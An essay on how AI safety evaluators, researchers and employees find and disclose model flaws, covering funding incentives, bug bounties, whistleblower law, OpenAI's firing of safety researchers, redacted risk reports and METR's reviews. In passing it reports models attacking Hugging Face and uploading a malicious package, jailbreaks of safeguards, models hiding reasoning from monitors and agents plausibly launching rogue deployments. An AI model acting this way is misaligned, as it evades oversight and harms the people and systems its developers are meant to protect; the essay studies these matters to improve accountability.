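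For-profit evaluators are growing too. Rayan Krishnan, the chief executive of Vals AI, told CNBC that his company had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026, and it announced a $40 million funding round in August. Vals AI tests how well models do the work of particular industries. Its investors will presumably want it to sell more tests, but how this affects its findings depends on who the buyers are. A bank choosing between two models wants to know their weaknesses, whereas a developer may want a good score to show the bank.

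A commercial testing service can openly let developers decide whether to share bad results. In February 2025, Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* announced that Scale, which also sells training data to AI developers, would test models under an agreement with the US government's AI safety institute. After testing, developers could choose whether to share their results with the institute. Scale argued that this would encourage more companies to volunteer for testing. That is likely, but companies with poor results would have the most reason to withhold them.

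### Could evaluators gain from alarming findings?

Some evaluators also have a reason to exaggerate. Many donors support this work because they fear AI will cause a catastrophe, and an organisation that keeps reporting that all is well may find it harder to raise money. Alarming results attract more journalists than reassuring ones. Evaluators' staff may share the donors' fears, since people worried about AI are more likely to want these jobs.

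An alarming finding helped make the case for the grant to FAR.AI. In its recommendation, Founders Pledge cites FAR.AI's finding that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused when asked for the same thing directly. Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on these topics by more than 50 percentage points. So the donors were rewarding a finding that was alarming, but that Google had also apparently taken seriously.

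METR's new funding is weaker evidence. METR announced it 24 days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The news had made the risks METR studies much more prominent. But donors made the commitments over six months, most of which came before the attack. Even donations made because of the attack would have been a response to a real event rather than to an exaggerated test result.

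METR also publicises results that are not alarming. Its *Why donate?* lists three examples of its work for potential donors, including a randomised trial in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. An organisation that thought only alarming results would bring in donations would probably have left the trial out.

Developers are also well placed to catch exaggeration. A company that reviews a report before publication has a strong incentive to look for mistakes that make its model seem too dangerous, and much less incentive to point out where the evaluator was too lenient. This review should therefore correct overstatement better than understatement, at least in reports on unreleased models. It does not cover what an evaluator later says in a fundraising appeal or an interview.

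The two pressures may not cancel out, because they can affect different decisions. An evaluator might study the most frightening scenario because donors care about it, then describe the result gently because it wants access to the next model. To measure either bias, someone could give a developer-funded evaluator and a donor-funded one the same model, access and time, and publish both reports whatever they found. A consistent difference across several models would suggest that funding mattered, provided the evaluators' methods were similar enough to rule out one simply being better at finding flaws.

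## Why do independent researchers, deployers and employees keep findings to themselves?

Hired evaluators are only a small share of the people who come across flaws in AI models. Academics and hobbyists probe the models from outside, companies that build products on them see how the models behave with real customers, and the developer's own employees often know about a problem first. None of these people depend on the developer for testing contracts, but they can lose their accounts, be sued or be fired for reporting a flaw, and they rarely gain much from it.

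### Testing without permission

An independent researcher usually tests a model through an ordinary customer account and must accept the developer's terms of use. These terms may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", as Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. On a broad reading, the first ban covers any attempt to work out how a safety filter works. The second covers a program that sends a model 10,000 prompts and saves the answers. Both are ordinary research methods. Red teamers also have to ask for dangerous material, so they can look like the people the terms are supposed to stop.

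A developer can respond to a researcher's findings by closing the researcher's account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. A ban can end a study halfway, and it stops the researcher from checking whether the company has fixed the problem. The studies this threat has prevented are hard to count, because a researcher who decides not to begin one publishes nothing about it.

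The legal risk is harder to judge. In 2022, the US Department of Justice said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, according to CyberScoop. But companies can still sue, and it isn't obvious that "security research" includes getting a chatbot to encourage self-harm. HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for companies, also notes that it is unclear under some privacy laws what counts as a reportable data breach. Researchers who get a model to reveal personal data could therefore cause legal trouble for the company as well as for themselves.

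Researchers who accept these risks may still not know whom to tell. In a talk on his co-authored paper *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) said that people who find a flaw tend to tell nobody, email one company, or post it on social media to claim credit first. Emailing one company is often inadequate because the same jailbreak may work on other developers' models, which would remain exposed. Posting it publicly alerts all the affected developers, but also criminals.

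### A standard report and a safe harbour

Longpre and his co-authors proposed borrowing the arrangements software companies use for security flaws. The first is a standard form on which the finder would state which system had the flaw and when, describe how to reproduce it, say which of the company's policies it violates, and add tags to help the company decide how urgent it is.

For flaws in a model's answers, they also recommend reporting how often the bad answer appears, since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 5 per cent of the time, a developer who tries it ten times has about a 60 per cent chance ($0.95^{10}$) of never seeing the harmful answer. Without the frequency, the developer might reasonably dismiss a genuine report as a mistake.

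Each developer would also run a disclosure programme, with a published policy and a website where people could report flaws anonymously and track their reports. Many companies offer only an email address. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would handle flaws that affect several companies, passing each report to everyone who could help fix the flaw, including developers, data suppliers and the makers of apps built on the models. It would set a period of secrecy for sensitive flaws, consider requests to extend it, and eventually inform the public.

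Under the safe harbour, the developer promises not to take legal action against a researcher unless it has evidence that the researcher broke its published testing rules. To address the concern about bans, the developer would have to make a similar promise about banning accounts. This is difficult because a criminal who wants a recipe for nerve gas can also claim to be a researcher. The developer could ask researchers to register in advance, but it would then be choosing its own testers again. Universities could vouch for researchers instead, but this would leave out the hobbyists and journalists whose reports Longpre also wants.

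A developer's promise not to sue binds only the developer, so a prosecutor or a person whose private data the model revealed could still take the researcher to court.

By late 2026, companies had adopted mainly the parts of these proposals closest to ordinary computer security. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. A week later, IBM (2025) published a safe harbour policy for good-faith testing of "a security flaw or vulnerability", which might not cover someone who showed that an IBM model gave biased hiring advice.

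In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a safe harbour for AI research, which companies can adopt as a common standard. It extends well beyond conventional security to unintended behaviour by AI systems. But it protects researchers only where a company has adopted it, and there is little evidence that the largest developers have done so. OpenAI and Anthropic had started bounty programmes by April 2025, as Longpre acknowledged, but neither appears to have adopted the whole package. The coordination centre still seems to be only a proposal.

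### What bug bounties buy

A bug bounty is a reward that a company pays to outsiders who report flaws. Google paid $12 million in one year for flaws in its software, according to Longpre. OpenAI announced in a November 2026 post that it would more than quadruple its rewards for critical findings and pay up to $172,000 for exceptional ones. Mediafax reproduced the post in *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*.

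Bounties encourage people to look for the flaws that companies pay for. Longpre and Appel found that developers who include AI systems in their bounties often accept only security flaws. Suppose a researcher who spends a month looking for security flaws has a 10 per cent chance of finding one worth $50,000. Her expected reward is $5,000. If she spends the month studying how a chatbot treats suicidal teenagers instead, she earns nothing and may lose her account.

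Companies have sensible reasons for keeping bounties narrow. People can usually agree on whether an attacker got into someone else's account, but they may not agree on whether a model's medical advice was bad. A bounty for every bad answer could also attract thousands of trivial screenshots. However, legal protection often covers only what the bounty covers, so a person who reports an excluded flaw may get no payment and no protection from a lawsuit.

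Some bounties also require secrecy. In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions on biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI chose the participants, who had to sign a confidentiality agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. Secrecy is right while such a jailbreak still works. But an agreement this broad, like OpenAI's contracts with hired evaluators, can also prevent participants from disclosing even that the safeguards failed.

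These confidentiality terms may keep away academics who need to publish, and those who join may have to keep quiet about anything else they notice. The company, however, can announce that nobody won the prize. It could let participants publish, with the dangerous details removed, once it has fixed the flaw or after a fixed period such as 90 days, and still keep most of the benefit of secrecy.

### Deployers and the cost of knowing

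Deployers see how a model behaves in real work, but they depend on the system card for most of what they know about its dangers. Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' notes. It can compare 500 summaries with the originals and discover that some leave out allergies, but it can't tell whether the developer already knew or whether the next update will make the problem worse. It is even less able to check the developer's claims about sabotage or weapons, because that would require a version of the model without safeguards and people with rare expertise.

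The hospital may not know which model it is using, since it may have bought the software from another company. Longpre and Appel note that developers' models are often built into well-known products without the public knowing. A hospital that reports the missing allergies to its software supplier has to rely on the supplier to tell the developer.

Testing is also a poor investment for a single deployer. Suppose 200 hospitals use the same model, a thorough test costs $30,000, and each hospital can expect to save $1,000 from what the test reveals. The test is worth $200,000 to the hospitals together, but any one of them would lose $29,000 by paying for it alone. Each would rather wait for another hospital to pay for it. They could split the cost, at $150 each, if someone organised them.

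Finding a flaw can then create expensive obligations. Once the hospital's staff have recorded that summaries omit allergies, the hospital has to check every summary by hand, stop using the product or knowingly continue to put patients at risk. It may have to tell patients and its insurer, and some laws require deployers to report serious problems. If it continues and a patient dies, its records can count against it, as a developer's test records can, whereas a hospital that never looked for flaws can at least say that it trusted the developer.

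Not knowing about a flaw may not protect a deployer in court, because failing to check can itself make the deployer liable. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline denied responsibility for what the chatbot had told him, but the tribunal disagreed and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. This was a small claim about a simple error, so it is weak evidence of how courts would treat a hidden flaw in an advanced model.

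There is little direct evidence that deployers suppress what they find. No survey seems to show how often they discover serious flaws in a developer's model, or what they do next. They have good reason to complain privately, because they want the developer to fix the product they are paying for, but much less reason to tell the public, since the publicity would embarrass them too. Private complaints may therefore be common even though outsiders rarely hear of them.

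### The dismissals at OpenAI

According to the New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to OpenAI in which 20 House Democrats cited the Times report. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter about the company's security.

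On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The date comes from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In 2025, Balesni and Korbak had led a paper, co-authored by Wang and others, that argued companies should preserve the ability to read a model's written reasoning. They feared that new designs would let models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

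The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, drafted a proposal that companies agree not to build such models. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar draft. Balesni said he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and had shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt after OpenAI authorised the two to speak.

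Korbak had a separate reason to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI had made Korbak its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records. The two communicated through OpenAI's internal Slack and Signal, an encrypted messaging app. People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access.

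On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

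The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons for firing them and put none in writing. Korbak wrote that a manager had told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job", as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI had objected to his speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

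Wang said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she had opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman then told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes Wang's dismissal the hardest to explain from the public record.

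All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. They said in an open letter that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied dismissing them or any other employee for raising safety concerns. It also said it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not say what this was. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, in which OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private. The company later told the Journal it had not approved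 the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

OpenAI does have secrets to protect. Mediafax relays a Reuters report that employees had warned for years that too many people could read its internal documents. In October, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executives' conference room. A new model design could be worth a lot to a rival or a foreign government. If one of the three had passed such a design to an outsider, most companies would have dismissed that person, regardless of the person's views on safety.

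The public doesn't know whether any of them did, what the further breach was, whether OpenAI explained it to the three, or who spoke to The Information. The disappearing messages make the first question harder to settle, because neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show what the researchers sent. Korbak called the disappearing-message setting a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. It would help to know whether OpenAI found other employees using it and let them stay.

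The House members asked OpenAI what the three had shared and with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside groups. They wanted answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

### Why the dispute can silence others

Other employees have to decide what to do without knowing whose account is true. Suppose an employee would lose $2 million in shares if OpenAI dismissed her. If OpenAI's account is true, she thinks a frank talk with an evaluator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting her dismissed, an expected loss of $2,000. If the researchers' account is true, she puts the chance at 1 in 20, an expected loss of $100,000. If she thinks the two accounts are equally likely, her expected loss is $51,000. Even if she is 90 per cent sure that OpenAI's account is true, her expected loss is $11,800, almost six times what it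 would be if she were certain.

She would bear this burden herself, while the public would get most of the benefit of warning an evaluator. So she might reasonably answer the evaluator's questions but volunteer nothing. This is a serious loss, because outsiders who receive millions of records need someone to tell them which ones matter.

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reported that Wang worried employees would be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on". Both have an interest in the dispute, and nobody has independently measured the effect. OpenAI says that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. Frightened employees are unlikely to say so publicly, so their silence is weak evidence either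 way.

OpenAI could reduce the fear without revealing anything about the three. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, their letter asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic offers a partial example. When it gave METR's staff access like an employee's, it told its own employees to share information with them except in listed categories, which include model architectures. Employees can follow this rule without guessing, but it would also stop them from telling METR that a new architecture hides the model's reasoning, the danger that most worried Balesni and Korbak.

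Even when employees are allowed to talk to outside evaluators, the public may not hear what they say. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, under an agreement OpenAI signed in November 2026, Apollo Research can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

### What whistleblower laws protect

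Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing people for making certain reports to certain recipients. The table compares California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, with the EU's rules and a bill before the US Senate.

| | California | European Union | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees, contractors, job applicants and others | People who develop or deploy AI |
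| What they may report | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk; violations of the frontier AI law | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | AI security vulnerabilities and AI violations |
| Whom they may tell | The state's Attorney General, federal authorities, their superiors, or colleagues with power to investigate | Their employer or the authorities; the public under strict conditions | Congress, the Justice Department or their employer |
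| Main gaps | Outside evaluators, journalists, and most smaller dangers that break no law | Dangers that break no EU rule; private contact with evaluators | Outside evaluators and journalists; the bill is not yet law |

Suppose a safety researcher learns that her company has cut a biological test from three weeks to four days. If she tells the Attorney General, California's law protects her only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the cut creates a catastrophic risk or violates the law, for example by breaking the company's published safety framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A short test often won't break the framework, because frameworks rarely promise a minimum length. The law doesn't protect her if she tells METR instead.

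An older California statute protects employees in any job who report a suspected violation of any law to the government or their superiors. This could matter because AI companies may break laws that don't mention AI. In November 2026, for example, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's general rules on unfair competition and public nuisance (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). But the older statute doesn't protect a private conversation with an evaluator either.

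The dismissed researchers would therefore have trouble relying on their contacts with METR and Greenblatt. Their warnings to executives and board members might count as protected reports if they described a serious enough danger or a violation of the law. In California, an employee must show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for a legitimate reason. Such a lawsuit could force OpenAI to explain the further breach of trust.

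EU law protects more people. Contractors can qualify, which may include an evaluator's staff, and since August 2026 the protection has covered breaches of the AI Act. A person can go public if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. A private warning to an evaluator normally fits none of these routes. The rules would probably also be little help to someone working for an American company in San Francisco.

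Senators from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. The bill would let an employee who suffered retaliation win her job back and twice her lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Although 22 groups had written in support, the Senate had only sent the bill to a committee by June 2026.

The bill's sponsors are also concerned about contracts that discourage employees from speaking. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* mentions AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements. Few employees can afford to give up their equity to remain free to criticise their company. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Kokotajlo said he did so at OpenAI in 2024.

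Even a strong law works slowly. An employee who wins her case after two years may get her salary back, but the model she warned about will probably have been replaced, and other developers may hesitate to hire her. Developers could provide some protection sooner by naming evaluators whom employees may tell about safety concerns, and by promising in employees' contracts not to punish anyone for reporting concerns to them. The promise could exclude the details of a secret design while still allowing an employee to warn that the design makes the model harder to monitor.

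## What cannot safely be published, and how can readers judge what is withheld?

Some findings would do harm if published in full, but a company can usually publish part of them. The dangerous part is usually how to reproduce the problem. A company can often leave that out and still report that testers found a problem, how serious it is, and whether the developer has fixed it.

Anthropic (2025) gave two reasons for removing text from the public version of its first report on sabotage by its own models. Some passages would have directly increased the risk of misuse, and others would have revealed commercially sensitive information for too little public benefit. Unpatched weaknesses, personal data and legal privilege can also justify secrecy, though to different degrees.

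### Reasons for secrecy

If a tester gets a model to write working instructions for a weapon, publishing the transcript would give those instructions to everyone. Publishing the prompt is nearly as dangerous while it still works. The developer can still report which safeguard failed, how long the testers needed and how much the answer added to what textbooks contain. OpenAI did some of this when it reported that AISI had jailbroken GPT-5.5 in six hours, without revealing the method.

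A weakness becomes much less dangerous once the developer has fixed it, so redactions of unpatched weaknesses should have an end date, although some fixes take a long time. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The blog rud.is (2026) reported that Anthropic described specific weaknesses in its monitoring only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. The worry about training data is specific to AI, because a future model could learn from the report where its own monitoring is weak. A developer that withholds such details can still publish how many serious weaknesses it knows of and how many previous ones it has fixed.

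Totals can be published without the names, illnesses and employers that records of real conversations may contain. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that its filters against biological weapons had been off for about 133 million exchanges on platforms that contractors used, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic searched the exchanges with a model, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the 62 and found a handful with potentially harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

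Readers can follow this search without seeing any conversations, but they can't tell what the model failed to flag. An outside reviewer could read a random sample of the unflagged exchanges, but the sample would have to be large. If a sample of 300 contained nothing harmful, the harmful share could still be as high as about 1 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), or 1.3 million exchanges.

Trade secrets are harder for outsiders to judge, because the company benefits from the secrecy and knows best what a technique is worth. The company could still say how much harder a secret design change has made the model to monitor, without describing the change itself. For example, it could report that its monitors now catch 60 per cent of planted misbehaviour, down from 90 per cent.

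Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. A company may have lawyers direct its investigation of a serious incident, partly so that a court can't order it to hand over the lawyers' report. In American law, the privilege generally covers the communications but not the underlying facts, so the company can still publish when the incident happened, which systems it affected and what has changed since. Showing the report to an outside evaluator may forfeit the privilege, so the company has a reason to withhold the report even from people it trusts.

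Many useful facts fall under none of these reasons. After Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained in a letter that the company had not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation its review of 141,006 test runs covered. The office also complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether anyone had warned it of the risk. Details of the review's scope would help readers judge it and would be of little use to an attacker. Disclosing whether there had been a warning might help someone sue Anthropic, but a lawsuit is a danger to the company, not to the public.

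### Why published questions can spoil a test

Secrecy can also protect the test. If a model's training data contain the questions and answers, the model can score well by reproducing memorized answers. Developers try to filter out this material, but a review published with Anthropic's August report found that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data, according to The Next Web.

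Even if no questions leak, a developer that knows what kinds of task a test contains can concentrate on those. If a safety test contains only English requests, for example, a developer with limited time might improve the model's refusals in English and neglect those in Hindi. The score would rise, but anyone who asked in Hindi could still get dangerous help.

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this problem as a game between an evaluator, who wants a model that does well on everything that matters to society, and a developer, who wants a high score. The evaluator knows only some of the relevant tasks, and the developer may know others from its own private tests. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, the developer decides what to train for, and then the evaluator runs the test. If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer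 trains for that list, and no scoring rule can guarantee the best model for society because the list may omit an important task.

Now suppose the evaluator keeps its list secret and draws one task from it at random. The developer does best to prepare for each task according to how likely it thinks that task is to be on the list. If it overestimates what the evaluator knows, it will even prepare for tasks the evaluator has never thought of. Let $\mu$ be the importance of each task to society and $\tilde\pi$ the developer's belief about what the evaluator might test. Society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is then at most

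$$4B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \tilde\pi).$$

$B$ is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task. $\mathrm{TV}$, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Secrecy therefore works best when the developer knows what matters to society and expects the evaluator to test for it.

One task gives a noisy score, so an evaluator will want to use more. With $k$ tasks, the variance of the score falls roughly in proportion to $1/k$. But the evaluator reveals those tasks when it publishes the results, and the developer learns what to expect next time. After $t$ rounds, the limit on society's loss is

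$$4B \cdot \frac{kt}{kt + N},$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks that matter. If $N$ is 400, the fraction reaches 9 per cent after ten rounds with four tasks each, and 44 per cent after ten rounds with 32. The formula gives only a loose upper limit, so its growth is more informative than the exact values.

Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind makes memorising answers less useful, but the developer still learns which kinds of task to prepare for. The evaluator also has to find out what its test leaves out, for example from users' complaints, and add tasks to cover it. In the model, society's loss can grow at first while the developer learns about the test, but it shrinks as the evaluator adds the missing tasks.

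Truong and colleagues checked these predictions in a partly synthetic experiment. They estimated eight underlying skills from the results of 48 AI systems on 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They then simulated a developer dividing a fixed capacity among the skills and an evaluator that knew tasks for only four of them, or 90 tasks out of 400. However many tasks the evaluator published, the developer fell short of the best result for society. When the evaluator used a secret random task instead, the developer came close to the best result if it knew about nearly all the skills and had enough sample tasks to train on.

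Truong and colleagues also ran the game for 200 rounds. If the evaluator never corrected its choice of tasks, society's loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. If the evaluator shifted a tenth or a fifth of its test towards the gaps each round, the loss peaked and then declined. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and updating rarely, which they say is how many benchmarks work by default.

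This experiment used real questions but not a real developer, and a real one may be slower to exploit a test. Evaluators may also be slow to fill gaps. HELM, a well-known collection of AI tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private tests can reduce public accountability. An evaluator could limit this loss of accountability by publishing questions once it has replaced them. It could also list the topics it tested, but only after the model's release. The developer could still use that list to prepare its next model, so the evaluator would have to keep adding topics.

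### Reporting in layers

A company can also give different readers different versions of the same report. Suppose testers find two ways around a company's monitoring of its AI agents. The public version might mention two serious weaknesses, one of which the company has fixed. A fuller version for the board or a regulator would add which systems were exposed, for how long, and what the second repair would cost. The evaluator would get the full records and enough access to check whether the first repair works.

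Brundage and colleagues propose giving the public a summary or a redacted report, and giving boards, executives and sometimes regulators the full version. They argue that publication alone cannot give people well-founded trust in the leading developers, because many important details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. They also think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies that check their own work.

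Under confidential review, the public has to trust a reviewer who may be mistaken or too friendly with the company, and other experts can't check evidence they can't see. Suppose a reviewer with full access has a 90 per cent chance of finding a serious flaw and, having found it, a 60 per cent chance of telling the public. The public then has a 54 per cent chance of hearing about the flaw. If the company instead published everything it safely could, outside experts might have a 50 per cent chance of finding the flaw, and they would nearly always report it. With these invented numbers, the two methods are almost equally good, and a slightly less candid reviewer would make confidential review worse than publication. Using both would give a 77 per cent chance if they succeed or fail independently, so a company that uses confidential review still has good reason to publish what it safely can.

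Anthropic already uses several layers of review. In an April 2026 risk report, it said it had shown the redacted text to an internal team that stress-tests its safety arguments and to technical employees more broadly, and would show it to some outside reviewers. It asks all the reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate. Anthropic says that since 29 April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, has had the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers. The Trust had not requested one when the August report appeared.

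Anthropic's safety framework now requires it to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports and lets it divide the unredacted material among several outside reviewers, according to a Benzinga article on Webull. Dividing the material limits the damage if one reviewer leaks something. But some dangers may be apparent only to someone who reads two parts together, such as one on what a model can do and another on what the monitoring misses.

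For the August report, Anthropic had its model Claude Mythos 5 compare a draft with internal documents and messages. The review criticised Anthropic for fully redacting one of the most informative incidents about the model's alignment, and argued that Anthropic could have published a more abstract account. According to The Next Web, Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair, but did not publish the incident. Readers know that something important is missing, but the review took only 24 minutes and was done by one of Anthropic's own products.

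Anthropic can publish a great deal about an incident when it chooses to. To let other researchers build on its analysis, it released the transcript in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. This doesn't prove that it could safely have published as much about the other incident, but it would help to know why Anthropic treated the two so differently.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

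An outside reviewer can tell the public quite a lot about text they can't read. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received a version of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 that included five passages missing from the public version. METR considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were right, whether it had weighed them reasonably against the public's interest, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

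Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and that "operational security" was another reason for the public safety redaction. It accepted that publishing the passages would do Anthropic some harm without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, but thought Anthropic could release some information from one passage with little harm. The redacted text did not have a large influence on METR's conclusions.

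A redaction notice covers only text removed from a report, not facts that were never in it. METR also received private answers to more than two dozen questions, and it did not judge whether Anthropic should have included each of those facts in the report. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power. METR learned privately, and then published, that the scan had failed to run on 4 per cent of them, which readers could not have learned from the redactions. Anthropic had done a basic manual check of those tasks, which substantially reduced METR's uncertainty.

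A notice also cannot disclose what the company itself has overlooked. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covered sabotage, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had not considered the platforms on which the biological filters were off. It now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low" instead of "very low", its original rating.

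The February report's table of contents lists one appendix only as "Appendix redacted". METR's second review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), covers only the section on automated research, not that appendix. METR wrote that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. The section relied heavily on unpublished evidence, but METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published it.

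The main evidence was a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none thought so. METR saw the questions and noticed that the most reassuring answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who thought the chance was 1 per cent would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was 40 per cent.

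Five employees had at first given more worrying answers, which Anthropic had followed up and disclosed in its system card. METR learned privately that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short, so Anthropic's summary was inaccurate. Publication and confidential review therefore each revealed part of the problem.

METR wrote two versions of this review. The original covers the report as it stood on 27 April 2026 and counts it as a significant issue that one employee never directly answered the question. The updated version assumes corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make, so it drops this issue and a smaller one. In its summary, METR says it had no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence, but a footnote explains that this assumes Anthropic will make the missing answer clear. *Review of Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the post that accompanied both versions,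 recommends the original. Publishing both lets readers see what Anthropic got wrong and what it agreed to correct.

In both versions, METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. METR based this view partly on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports of such automation during months of public use.

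Anthropic could have vetoed either review. But it had allowed METR to say publicly that the reviews were under way, so people would have noticed if one had never appeared. In the first review, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic redacted nothing in the second.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR tried a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) considers whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to unpublished information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to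 start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which parts of its unpublished information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could comment on it but had no right to approve it. This gave METR more editorial independence than it had in its reviews for Anthropic.

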